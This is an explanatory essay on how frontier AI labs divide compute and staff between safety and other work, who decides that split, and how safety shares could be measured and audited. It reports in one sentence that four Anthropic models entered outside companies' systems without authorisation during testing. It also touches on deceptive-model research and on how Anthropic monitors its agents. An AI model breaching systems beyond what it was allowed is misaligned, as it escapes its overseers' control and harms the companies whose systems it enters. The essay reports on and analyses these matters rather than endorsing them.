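# How AI labs divide computing power and staff between safety and other work, and who oversees the division

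## What is there to divide inside an AI lab?

A frontier AI lab is a company, or a unit of one, that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Computing power and skilled people are both scarce, and each lab divides them among building stronger models, serving paying customers with current ones, and safety work. Safety work means finding out whether a model might cause serious harm and making that less likely. Every lab makes this division, even if no one writes it down, and it limits how much safety work can happen.

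### Compute and its uses

"Compute" is the field's word for the use of specialised chips to train, test and run AI models. Its natural unit is the chip-hour, which is one chip working for one hour. Chips differ a good deal in power, so analysts convert them into a common measure, usually the H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. The research institute Epoch AI takes the peak number of low-precision operations that a chip can perform, divides it by the H100's figure, and multiplies by the number of chips (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. The result measures capacity, and how much useful work a lab gets out of it depends on the lab's software and scheduling.

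Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of 1.74 million H100-equivalents available to OpenAI at the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million, up from about 103,000 two years earlier. Running all year, that stock would provide about 15 billion H100-equivalent hours, and one per cent of it would equal about 17,400 H100s running continuously. The labs have kept building since. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's lab, would have about 1.44 million chips running by late December 2026 if Musk's schedule holds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*. That figure counts individual chips rather than H100-equivalents. Most of them are more powerful than an H100, and SpaceXAI rents some of them to Anthropic.

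A large part of any lab's computing power serves customers. Each time someone asks a chatbot a question, chips run the finished model to produce the answer, a process called inference. Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 compute for serving customers and half for research and training. The proportions vary between labs. Tom's Hardware calculated in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that serving customers took at most 27 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026.

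Capability research aims to make models more able. Final training runs are the smaller part of it. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about a tenth of that going to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for smaller-scale experiments, synthetic data generation and basic research. This split matters for budgeting because managers can postpone, shrink or reorder experiments, whereas a final run ties up a large block of linked chips for weeks or months and is costly to interrupt.

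Safety research uses the same chips in much the same ways. A team may train a model with a deliberate flaw, such as a habit of deceiving its user under certain conditions, and then test ways to detect or remove it. Another team may run a new model through many thousands of test tasks to learn whether it can break into computer systems, or whether it behaves differently when there are signs that somebody is watching. Some of this work takes little computing power, but some needs a model as large as the lab's best, because the behaviour being studied may not appear in a small one.

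Safeguards are systems that monitor or restrict models in use. A misuse classifier, for instance, is a smaller model that checks a conversation and blocks the answer if it looks like help with a weapon. The demand for safeguards grows with customer traffic, since a classifier that checks every conversation has to run more often when customers write more. Safety research has no such link to traffic. If a lab combines the two in one figure for "safety compute", that figure can therefore grow just because the lab has more customers.

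Labs also give compute to their own employees, who use the models to write code and run experiments. In a May 2026 interview, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, listed the company's uses of compute as model development, internal use and serving customers (transcribed by Sozai as *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*). The list does not include safety as a separate use, so outsiders cannot tell from it how much compute goes to safety.

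Finally, some capacity stands idle because chips fail, jobs end before the next ones are ready, and labs keep spare capacity for peak customer traffic. Some of this is waste, but any careful operator would keep some in reserve.

### Who the safety staff are

Safety staff here means people whose main job is safety research, safety evaluation or safeguards, whichever unit employs them. Their work borders on two other fields, and a headcount can change a lot depending on where one draws the boundaries.

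When a model might help someone make a dangerous virus, an evaluator tests whether it can and how much help it gives, and a safeguards engineer builds the classifier that blocks such requests. Both belong to the safety staff, who study and restrain the model's own behaviour. A product policy specialist decides which questions about biology a student may ask, which ones a verified laboratory may ask, and what the terms of use forbid. Most product policy concerns matters less serious than mass casualties, such as election advertising or medical advice. Information security engineers protect the company's systems and data from intruders, including thieves who could copy the model and run it without the classifier.

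Security and safety work overlap. If an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision) finds a way out of its test environment, both security and safety staff have work to do. But hiring more people to guard a lab's servers does not increase the number who study what its models do.

Staff totals are small relative to the sums of money involved. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to its share prospectus, as cited by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It is hard to measure how many of a lab's staff do safety work and what share of its compute they receive. A safety share is a fraction of a stated total, and the choice of total matters. For example, if half of a lab's compute serves customers and the other half goes to research, a tenth of its research compute is a twentieth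 of all its compute.

### Why compute is an odd thing to budget

Most budgets divide money, which a department can save for later if the finance office allows it. But a chip-hour that nobody uses is lost, even though the lab has usually paid for it.

Labs respond by running other work when customer traffic is low. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* that most chips at Project Rainier, the data centres Amazon built for Anthropic, served customers. Anthropic used a portion of the chips for training in the evening and paused that training by day, when customer traffic rose. Work that can stop and start at short notice is thus much easier to accommodate than work that cannot. This suits some safety research, such as large batches of tests with no deadline, but not an evaluation that has to finish before a product launch.

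The total is also hard to change quickly, because a lab that wants more chips next year should have ordered them already. In April, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for capacity that it expected to come online from 2027. OpenAI's November 2026 contract with the cloud firm TensorWave covers 457 megawatts over six years (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). For comparison, all the data centres that OpenAI used at the end of 2025 drew about 1,900 megawatts.

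Many of these contracts require the lab to pay whether or not it uses the chips. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud business by April 2036 or pay the difference, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Rao said in the Sozai transcript that a company that buys too much compute goes out of business, and one that buys too little cannot serve its customers and falls behind the frontier. Some agreements are easier to leave. SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, and either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice, according to Willison (2026), citing SpaceX's prospectus.

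A lab therefore makes two different decisions about compute. It decides how much to obtain a year or more in advance, based on a forecast, and then decides week to week how to divide what it has. Safety work can lose out in the forecast without anyone opposing it. If the lab signs a contract without asking how many chips it will need to evaluate the next model, those chips will later have to come out of another unit's allotment.

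Between deliveries of chips, a lab's supply of compute is more or less fixed and demand exceeds it, so one unit's gain is another's loss. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described an industry that does not buy enough compute to meet full demand even at record levels of spending. Rao said that Anthropic could serve billions of dollars of revenue with the compute its employees use when they work with its models. The lab has already paid for its chips, so when it uses them for safety research, it gives up whatever the next claimant would have done with them.

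Rao denied that the talks about allocation at Anthropic are zero-sum. Over a longer period he has a point, because researchers who find a more efficient way to run a model free up chips for everyone. This helps training too, since some training methods consist largely of running the model repeatedly. But he also said that model development keeps a minimum amount of computing power even if this makes it harder to serve customers, which is a trade-off even when the teams discuss it amicably. A lab can ease the shortage by buying capacity at short notice, though at a higher price per unit, as Tom's Hardware reported from Anthropic's prospectus.

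Chips are also only partly interchangeable. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia for all its purposes, but Rao said that this took years of investment. Tom's Hardware reported that SpaceXAI found the mixed generations of chips at its older site inefficient for training its own model, and rented the site to Anthropic for serving customers. A safety team allocated 5,000 H100-equivalents may get old chips scattered over several sites, on which it cannot train a large model. To be meaningful, an allocation has to specify the kind of chips and the hours as well as the quantity.

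### Why staff and chips belong in one plan

A team needs both researchers and chips to run experiments, and a shortage of either limits how much of the other it can use. Suppose each researcher can keep *k* chips busy with worthwhile experiments, and the team has *N* researchers and *C* chips. The number of chips in useful work is then the smaller of *C* and *N* × *k*. With 30 researchers and *k* at 100, the team can use 3,000 chips. If management doubles its allotment from 3,000 chips to 6,000, half of them sit idle until more researchers arrive. If management instead doubles the number of researchers and leaves the chips at 3,000, each researcher has, on average, half the chips he or she could use.

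The model is crude, since some safety research is theoretical and needs hardly any compute, and *k* rises when experiments get larger or when AI agents run them with little human help. But it highlights how long each resource takes to move or add. Managers can reassign existing chips in days, while hiring a good researcher takes months and adding data-centre capacity takes a year or more. A lab that plans to double its safety research next year therefore has to start hiring well before it reassigns chips, and compute promised without more staff may go unused.

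Computing power and staff also affect each other through recruitment. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg tried to attract leading researchers in 2025 with very large pay packages and a promise of "industry-leading levels of compute". A safety team that is known to wait for chips will find it harder to hire, and with fewer people it will have a weaker claim to chips when the lab next divides them.

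### Who can decide what

A lab divides these resources at three levels. The board of directors appoints the chief executive and typically approves the annual budget and the largest contracts. It meets a few times a year and sees summaries. Top management, meaning the chief executive and the heads of the main functions, divides compute and staff positions between units such as research, product and safety. Each unit then divides its share between teams and projects, and decides the order in which jobs run on the chips.

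A safety team can lose resources at any of these levels. If the board approves a contract for new capacity, top management gives 40 per cent of it to research, and the head of research gives 10 per cent of that to safety, then safety research gets 4 per cent of the new capacity. The head of research can halve that share without changing the figures that top management set or the board saw. It therefore matters who at each level holds the decision right, meaning the recognised power to make, block or reverse a given decision.

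When a lab is part of a larger company, the parent company's executives divide computing power among its businesses before the lab can divide its own share between safety and capability research. Google says about half of its machine learning computing goes to its cloud business. The rest is split between Google DeepMind and other uses, such as recommendation systems. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's share is slightly under half of the total, including the cloud computing that runs its models for customers.

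Here, a budget is a plan that assigns stated amounts of compute and numbers of staff positions to units for a stated period. A budget committee is a standing group of managers that draws up and revises the budget, and it would sit at the level of top management. A floor is a minimum allocation that the ordinary budget procedure cannot cut. The idea is already familiar in the industry, though for work other than safety. Rao, for example, spoke of "a level of compute for model development that we will not go below".

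A reserve is compute or posts that the committee leaves unassigned at the start of a period so that it can assign them later, for example when an evaluation finds something alarming in a model. An unfilled post costs nothing, but reserved chips cost money every hour, so it makes sense to use them in the meantime for work that can stop at short notice. The units that own that work have to accept beforehand that it will be stopped when the committee needs the chips.

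## Who decides today how a lab's compute and staff are divided?

At Google, company leaders decide which work gets chips first, according to Sundar Pichai, chief executive of its parent company Alphabet. Google gave only a general description of this process in May 2026, without naming a committee or its rules. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has promised computing power to new recruits himself, though this reveals little about the company's procedure. Anthropic's share prospectus does not disclose how the company decides the split between training, research and serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware. Outsiders must therefore rely mostly on what former employees remember and on accounts that show where the money went.

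### Google

According to a Bloomberg News article by Julia Love, republished in full by Advisor Perspectives, Google said it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for directing compute to its most important priorities, and that it balances the needs of current customers and users with long-term investment in research. Pichai has said that company leaders focus on making sure Google DeepMind can build cutting-edge models, "because it's a foundation for everything we do". So people above the lab divide the chips, and they give frontier models high priority. It is unclear who these leaders are, how often they revisit the division, and whether a team that loses chips can appeal.

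Other demands on Google's chips are large. Google Cloud's backlog of contracted work not yet recorded as revenue nearly doubled in one quarter to more than $460 billion. Google also has deals to share its chips with Anthropic and Meta. Current and former employees told Bloomberg that researchers sometimes feel they are losing compute to paying customers, and that the search and cloud units compete for the same chips. Research could lose out because a cloud contract binds Google to deliver, whereas management can change a researcher's allotment.

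Google Brain, one of the two labs that Google merged in 2023 to form Google DeepMind, used a very different system. Each researcher received credits to spend on chips in an internal market, where the price rose and fell with demand. Andrew Dai and Anna Goldie, who have both since left Google, described this system to Bloomberg. Goldie said researchers pooled their credits and used those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday. DeepMind, the other lab, had a more top-down structure. Google still keeps a pool of compute for individual researchers, but Dai said supply is tight when the company is training large models.

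Under the credit system, a researcher could start a project that no manager had asked for, if it was small enough. Dai's experience shows how this has changed. In the summer of 2025, he noticed that Gemini, Google's main AI model, could not tell from photographs who was winning a board game, and he wanted to build a model that understood images better. After discussing it with colleagues, he concluded that he would not get enough compute for it at Google, and he left to found a company. He did not describe a formal refusal. He said that researchers who want more compute now often choose short-term questions whose answers could go into the next version of Gemini, because leadership finds these easier to justify.

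Other former employees gave similar accounts. Ioannis Antonoglou, who left in 2024, felt that Google gave too little compute to post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model after its initial training. Tom McGrath, who left in 2023, said that at the leading labs in general, researchers who join the big training run can expect compute and promotion, while those who stay out may get no chips. Goldie said that as a founder she no longer has to ask "like 10 layers above me for permission". Google offered her more compute to stay when she was about to leave. A researcher can thus gain chips by threatening to resign, but only if management badly wants to keep that person.

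Dai also said that a large training run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and that some people abandoned their work as a result. He did not say whether the pause affected any safety projects. If he is right, a team at Google could temporarily lose its allotment when a training run needed the chips. For a safety team, this would be worse than a small allotment from the start, because the team would already have planned its experiments and hired people to run them.

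Most of these accounts come from named people describing their own experience, which makes them better evidence than the anonymous complaints about paying customers. But the named critics have all left Google, most of them to found companies that need to attract staff and investors, so they have an interest in presenting Google as a hard place to get things done. Some of their memories are two or three years old. None of them was discussing safety research, although McGrath now works on a closely related problem at Goodfire, a startup that studies the inner workings of AI models. Their accounts make it plausible that a safety project with no link to the next Gemini would struggle to get compute, but they do not show that this has happened.

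### Anthropic

Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026. The economist Li Gan analyses the filing in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a paper on how labs should pay for safety research. In the passage Gan quotes, Anthropic describes running its compute as "a single, fungible pool" (one unit can stand in for another) and directing it among research, model development, serving customers and internal use. On this description, no part of the company owns its chips, and a safety team, like any other team, has the use of some only until management wants them elsewhere.

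The pool of compute is not entirely uniform. Anthropic warns investors that it may hold leased or dedicated infrastructure that is poorly suited to its needs if they change. Gan gives the example of compute that was built for training and remains after the training has ended.

Gan also quotes Anthropic as saying that it plans and assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Large companies rarely write this about their biggest expense. An ordinary budget sets an amount for each unit, and managers later compare it with what the unit used. If Anthropic plans only the total, the division between uses is more like a series of ongoing decisions, and nobody can check afterwards whether safety research got what management intended. Gan concludes that labs do not yet keep the accounts needed to audit such a division. But the phrase may describe only Anthropic's financial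 planning. Its engineers could still keep detailed records of which team runs which job, and the company has at least once estimated how much of its research compute went to safety, using labels that covered a single week.

Rao, the chief financial officer, described a minimum level of compute for model development. This is at least one working rule, and it protects the work that makes models stronger. It is unclear from his account who makes the final decision when talks about allocation end without agreement.

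Anthropic's management has also held back training for security reasons. According to The Indian Express (2026), the company delayed the initial training of a new advanced model by more than a month to improve its protections against theft. It also suspended certain cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training exercises after four of its models entered outside companies' systems without authorisation during testing. These decisions show that someone at Anthropic can stop capability research and is sometimes willing to. But the newspaper's account of the filing does not cover how the chips intended for the new model were used during the delay. In a shared pool, they could have gone to safety research, to customers or to another training run.

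### What Anthropic's accounts show

Accounts are a poor substitute for a description of the procedure, but they do show what management chose. Anthropic's compute cost $7.3 billion in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, and $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026 alone. Tom's Hardware used figures from the prospectus to work out how the spending divided, with its own estimates for free access and for the remainder:

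| Compute spending at Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3 times |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | 5.4 times |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9 times |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8 times |

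Gan reads the accounts as showing that at least 73 per cent of compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. The arithmetic is right, since the $2.38 billion cost of serving customers is 26.6 per cent of the $8.95 billion spent on compute. The 73 per cent is a minimum, presumably because the cost of serving customers includes some expenses besides compute.

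This share includes more than research, though. If free users account for as much as Tom's Hardware allows, 66 per cent remains, and that still includes the compute that Anthropic's employees use when they work with Claude, whether or not they are researchers. Gan makes the same reservation and accepts that the true research share could be lower. The figures also measure dollars rather than chip-hours. If Anthropic pays more for the chips it uses in training than for the ones that serve customers, research will account for a larger share of its spending than of its computing power.

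The fall in the share of Anthropic's compute spending that goes to serving paying customers is clearer than the share itself. The share was at most 44 per cent in the first half of 2025 and at most 27 per cent a year later. Gan gives an upper limit of 38 per cent for all of 2025, which together with the $7.3 billion total implies about 35 per cent for the second half of that year. Anthropic spent $6.6 billion more on compute in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025, and only about a fifth of the increase went to serving paying customers.

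Anthropic states in the prospectus that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. Each dollar it spent on serving customers brought in about $1.14 of revenue in the first half of 2025 and about $6.84 in the first half of 2026. Using a dollar's worth of compute for research instead therefore meant giving up about six times as much revenue as before, yet the share of compute going to research and internal use rose from about half to two thirds. Gan infers that Anthropic values using compute for research more than the revenue the same compute would earn from customers.

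I find no better explanation in the accounts, but several things weaken the inference.

The $6.84 is an average, and the next dollar of serving capacity might have earned less. More efficient software also let Anthropic serve each customer with less compute, so part of the fall in the customers' share happened without anyone deciding on it. Research is also a commercial investment. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's business plan centers on using AI to improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

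A decision to favour research does not automatically benefit safety research. The $5.93 billion covers safety research, capability research and internal use without separating them. Management could double this sum without giving safety research any more chips, and the accounts would not show that safety had been left out of the increase.

### OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI's split has moved in the opposite direction from Anthropic's. Gan cites estimates by Epoch AI that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half of its compute in 2025. Research did not shrink, because total spending rose. Epoch AI cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and half of that would be about $8 billion, up from about $5 billion for research and development in 2024. A unit's share can fall while its resources grow, which is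 one reason managers and their critics can give opposite accounts of the same budget.

The total for 2026 is much larger again. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute. His testimony covers how much compute OpenAI buys, and Epoch AI's estimates cover how the company has divided it. Neither shows who divides the compute among research, products and safety work, or the procedure and disputes behind the division.

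OpenAI also has no operational control over some of the chips that run its models, so it cannot move them to safety research. Microsoft uses these chips to sell access to the models through its own cloud service, and OpenAI receives part of the revenue. Epoch AI estimates that including the chips would raise OpenAI's total by around 25 per cent.

Meta's frontier lab competes for resources with a very profitable older business, which uses AI to choose the posts and advertisements people see. Outside estimates that Epoch AI cites put the split between this work and frontier AI at roughly half and half in mid-2025. Meta turned sharply towards frontier AI later that year. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that the split has since shifted towards the frontier lab, but has no firm figure.

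Zuckerberg's promise to recruits is the clearest case among these companies of a chief executive personally committing compute. The promise covered the lab as a whole, so it is little evidence of how Meta Superintelligence Labs divides its chips internally. Meta also got part of the extra capacity through large cloud contracts with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave from late 2025, so the lab's gain may not have come entirely from the advertising systems.

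### Who decides on posts

There is less evidence about staff than about chips. Zuckerberg personally helped recruit senior researchers, but most hiring at a company of Meta's size must happen far below him. The former Google researchers talked about access to chips, but did not explain who approves a new post or how a team argues for one. Anthropic's headcount of about 5,300 covers the whole company and does not show how many posts the safety teams asked for or got.

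The accounts suggest that approving a post is the smaller part of the decision. Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 came to more than $1.1 million per person employed at the end of September, including lawyers and sales staff. The figure is probably much higher for researchers who run large experiments.

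## How much goes to safety, and how can anyone tell?

Anthropic estimated that about 6 per cent of the compute it used for AI research in one week of July 2026 went to safety work. It published the estimate on 17 September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reported that Anthropic described its methods so that other labs could make the same measurements.

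### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's sample ran from 13 to 20 July. The total covered compute used for AI research and development, but not for serving customers. Safety work included alignment research (getting a model to act as its developers intend), interpretability (studying a model's inner workings) and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Soni reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic counted work as capability research if it advanced safety and capability equally. Anthropic calls its figures conservative for this reason.

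Suppose a team trains a model to notice and correct its own mistakes, which makes it both safer to rely on and better at its job. If whoever labels the project judges the two benefits equal, all of the project's chip-hours count as capability research. If they judge the safety benefit slightly larger, the rule no longer applies, and the whole project may count as safety work. The classification therefore depends heavily on who makes that judgment.

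The rule also leaves some work with real safety value in the other 94 per cent. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company's stance on AI legislation, objects to its massive internal spending on compute to speed up AI research. Counting mixed work as safety work would do little to answer his objection, because even if safety's true share were double the published one, 88 per cent would still go elsewhere.

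One week is a small sample, and safety's share of compute can change even when the amount of safety work doesn't. If a lab uses 60 units of compute for safety research and 940 for capability research, safety gets 6 per cent. If the lab halves its capability research for a week, safety research still uses 60 units, but its share rises to 11 per cent of the new total of 530. A large training run lowers the share. Anthropic intends to publish the measurements regularly, which will help, especially if it fixes the sample weeks in advance.

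Safety research accounts for a smaller share of Anthropic's total compute. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use took about two thirds of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026. If the July share applied to all of that, safety research used roughly 4 per cent of Anthropic's compute, at a cost of about $356 million over the half-year. This conversion is rough because it treats all internal use as research and assumes that spending is proportional to chip-hours.

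### The disputed 12 per cent

Anthropic published a second figure, 12 per cent, and press accounts disagree about its meaning. Soni wrote that the safety share rose to 12 per cent for research that AI carried out. Infobae and Business Today, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, reported the same. EconoTimes, in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, instead reported that AI-driven research used 12 per cent of the company's AI research compute. Ghaffary wrote in Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6 to 12 per cent of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research.

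Soni's reading is very probably right. Ghaffary's range makes sense only if both numbers are safety shares, and no other account supports the EconoTimes article, which appeared five weeks after the others. The number of outlets on each side is weak evidence, though, because all these accounts rest on the same post. Ghaffary's wording is imprecise in other ways, since the total was research compute rather than all computing resources, and safety work covers much more than monitoring.

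The two figures also put an upper limit on the share of research compute that AI-driven research used. Suppose that share was *x*. Its safety work then used 0.12*x* of all research compute. This cannot be more than the 0.06 used by all safety work, so *x* was at most one half. If *x* was a quarter, safety work used 4 per cent of the compute for the rest of Anthropic's research.

It is unclear whether either figure includes the compute that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time. Anthropic screens every action before an agent carries it out. A second system reviews the agents' activity afterwards and refers about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers, according to Business Today. If Anthropic counts this monitoring as safety work, its safety share will tend to rise as agents take on more of the research,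 just as compute for misuse classifiers grows with customer traffic.

Anthropic chose to track compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, in a phrase Wheatley quotes. This is sensible, since buying and using chips leaves a trail of contracts, bills and job records. But Anthropic also concedes that compute is an imperfect measure of safety investment, because some safety research relies more on human expertise. A team that uses 6 per cent of the compute could therefore be doing a much larger share of the research.

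### Safety in the prospectus

In a draft of its share prospectus, Anthropic gives no figure for its spending on safety research and says that the returns on its safety investments are currently unclear, according to the Indian Express's summary of the draft, which Reuters had reviewed. The draft omits the figure despite having roughly 80 pages on risk factors and 48 on the business itself.

Anthropic also acknowledges in the draft that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers. This is franker than its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, who denied that talks about allocation are zero-sum. The company also explains why safety research has difficulty competing. New models drive usage and revenue, so Anthropic believes it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to keep up with rivals. Frequent releases give model developers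 a commercial reason to ask for chips, and create more work for the people who evaluate each model before launch.

Anthropic might struggle to produce an annual figure for safety spending even if it wanted to. It would have to classify a year of computing jobs and divide the salaries of people who do several kinds of work, whereas the July estimate covers only one week of compute.

### Comparing labs and counting people

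Comparing labs requires knowing each lab's total compute and how much of it goes to safety. Epoch AI estimates total compute for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. These estimates combine research, training and serving customers, so figures for safety have to come from the labs themselves.

Anthropic has suggested that other labs publish comparable measurements but acknowledges that no standard method exists. A lab with a looser rule for counting mixed work as safety could report a safety share of 10 per cent while doing less safety research than Anthropic.

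A safety headcount means little without a date and a definition of safety staff. To work out a safety share from Anthropic's total headcount, someone would first have to count its safety staff by a stated rule. An engineer who spends two days a week on evaluations might count as one safety employee, two fifths of one, or none. A lab that gathers its safety staff in one department will also appear to have more of them than a lab that spreads the same number across its product teams.

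Counting hours instead of people would account for part-time safety work, but most of the hours would be self-reported. Anthropic used similar evidence in its February 2026 risk report, when it drew on a survey about the use of its models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of the report and thought the survey results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. A survey of working time would cover a different subject, but it could easily have the same faults.

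### One invented lab, several safety shares

A hypothetical lab has 100,000 H100-equivalents and 2,000 employees. Customers use 40,000 of the chips, misuse classifiers use 4,000, and 6,000 are idle. Research uses the other 50,000, including 3,000 for safety work. Of the lab's 500 research staff, 100 do safety research or evaluations. The lab also has 40 engineers who build safeguards.

| What the invented lab counts as safety | Stated total | Safety share |
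|---|---|---|
| Safety research compute | All compute | 3% |
| Safety research compute | Research compute | 6% |
| Safety research and safeguards compute | All compute | 7% |
| Safety researchers and evaluators | Research staff | 20% |
| All safety staff, including safeguards engineers | All staff | 7% |

Every figure in the table is correct, so the lab's press office could truthfully announce that a fifth of its research staff work on safety, and a critic could just as truthfully reply that safety research gets 3 per cent of the chips.

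Now suppose that customer traffic doubles and the lab buys enough chips to handle it. Customers use 80,000 chips and the classifiers use 8,000, while everything else stays the same, so the total is 144,000. The combined share of safety research and safeguards rises from 7 per cent to 7.6 per cent. Safety researchers have as many chips as before, but their share of all compute falls from 3 per cent to 2.1 per cent. Their share of research compute is still 6 per cent.

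Safety researchers in this lab have 30 chips each on average, while the other 400 researchers share 47,000, or nearly 118 each. Safety research may need less compute, or the safety researchers may be waiting for chips they cannot get. A budget committee cannot tell which from the averages alone, but it has good reason to ask.

### A method for publishing the division

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a procedure by which labs could publish how they divide their compute and let outsiders check it. The procedure is designed to verify a slowdown in which labs would move compute from capability research to other uses, so it mainly separates capability research from everything else. Checking a safety budget would involve the same basic steps but require finer categories.

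The lab first logs every job that runs on its chips. It records the hours used, the type of chip and the period, and classifies the job as research, serving customers, internal use of models, or monitoring. For research jobs, it also records the owner, the code and the datasets. In Dean and Larsen's mock-up of such a log, one research job has used 96,000 hours on GB200 chips, and its entry lists a training script and a collection of web text. For jobs that serve customers, the lab records the account, the model, the amount of text processed, and whether the output feeds into later training. It keeps a transcript only if its agreement with the customer allows it to retain data.

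Related entries are also linked. A research job is linked to the AI agent that started it, if there was one, and to any jobs or agents it started. A monitoring job is linked to the work it monitors. An employee's conversation with an agent uses little compute, but the agent may then start a large experiment, and someone reading the log has to be able to connect the two.

The next step is to convert the hours into a single unit, such as H100-equivalents, so that an hour on an old chip counts for less than an hour on a new one. Dean and Larsen want labs to publish the conversion ratios they use.

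Staff and AI models then sort the jobs. Dean and Larsen count anything that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also benefits safety. This is stricter than Anthropic's rule, which classifies a project as capability research only when it benefits safety and capabilities equally. A project that mainly serves safety but also makes models slightly more useful would probably count as safety work at Anthropic and as capability research under Dean and Larsen's rule. The lab also estimates how much compute is idle, including spare chips, downtime and new equipment not yet in use.

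The result would look something like the following. The numbers are Dean and Larsen's illustration and describe no actual lab.

| Category in the example disclosure | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the output feeds into training | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Non-capability research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

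Capability and non-capability research together take 68 per cent of compute in this example, and non-capability research takes 5.9 per cent of that share. This is close to Anthropic's July figure, but the definitions differ. Non-capability research can include work unrelated to safety, such as a study of AI's effect on wages, and it excludes safety research that makes models more capable.

Dean and Larsen suggest that labs could publish such a disclosure every two weeks. It would include the method, the known discrepancies, an estimated error rate and short descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capability projects. The lab would choose the projects at random, weighted by compute, so a project using twice as many chip-hours would be twice as likely to appear. They also want misreporting to carry a penalty.

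If a tenth of the compute in this category really belonged under capability research, the probability that 30 independently drawn descriptions would miss all of it is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. If only a fiftieth were mislabelled, the probability would be 55 per cent. Both figures assume that a reader can recognise a mislabelled project from a short description, which may be optimistic.

Finally, a third-party auditor verifies the disclosure. Dean and Larsen do not think the basic procedure would withstand labs that had strong reasons to cheat, but they argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If they mean 6 per cent of all compute, that would be accurate enough for their purpose, because an error of that size could not hide the change in their illustration of a slowdown, where capability research falls from 66 per cent of compute to 20 per cent. But an auditor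 could not confirm that a lab had raised its safety research from 4 per cent to 5, because the possible error is larger than the entire 4 per cent for non-capability research in their example.

The log may be more useful for a safety budget than the published percentages, because managers could use it to see whether a team received the chips they had assigned to it. Dean and Larsen also expect that chief executives and boards would check their figures more carefully if they had to publish them, to avoid making false statements.

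### Mixed work and relabelling

Relabelling means counting work as safety work to meet a target without changing the work. It can happen without anybody lying, because some work serves both safety and other purposes. A test of whether a model can break into computer systems is a safety evaluation, but it also shows the developers how well the model writes code. Research on making a model follow instructions more reliably helps prevent accidents, and customers also like the result. A manager who is short of a safety target will be tempted to count each such project as safety work, and each decision may be defensible on its own.

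A lab's incentive to inflate its safety figure depends on how people use the figure. Anthropic had a reputation to protect when it published its July estimate, but it had no target to meet, and its rule for ties lowered the result. If it had first promised safety 10 per cent of research compute, the classification of every disputed project would have affected someone's bonus or budget, and a reported 10 per cent would have been less convincing than the 6 per cent it did report.

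A lab can make relabelling harder by reporting mixed work as a separate category. If 6 per cent of research compute is plainly safety work, 10 per cent is mixed and 84 per cent is plainly capability research, the safety share is between 6 and 16 per cent, depending on how much of the mixed work counts as safety. A sudden shift from the mixed category to the safety one would also be easy to spot. When a lab changes its definitions, it can publish one period's figures under both the old and the new rules. It also helps if the people who label projects work outside the units whose targets depend on the labels.

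### What outside evaluators could check

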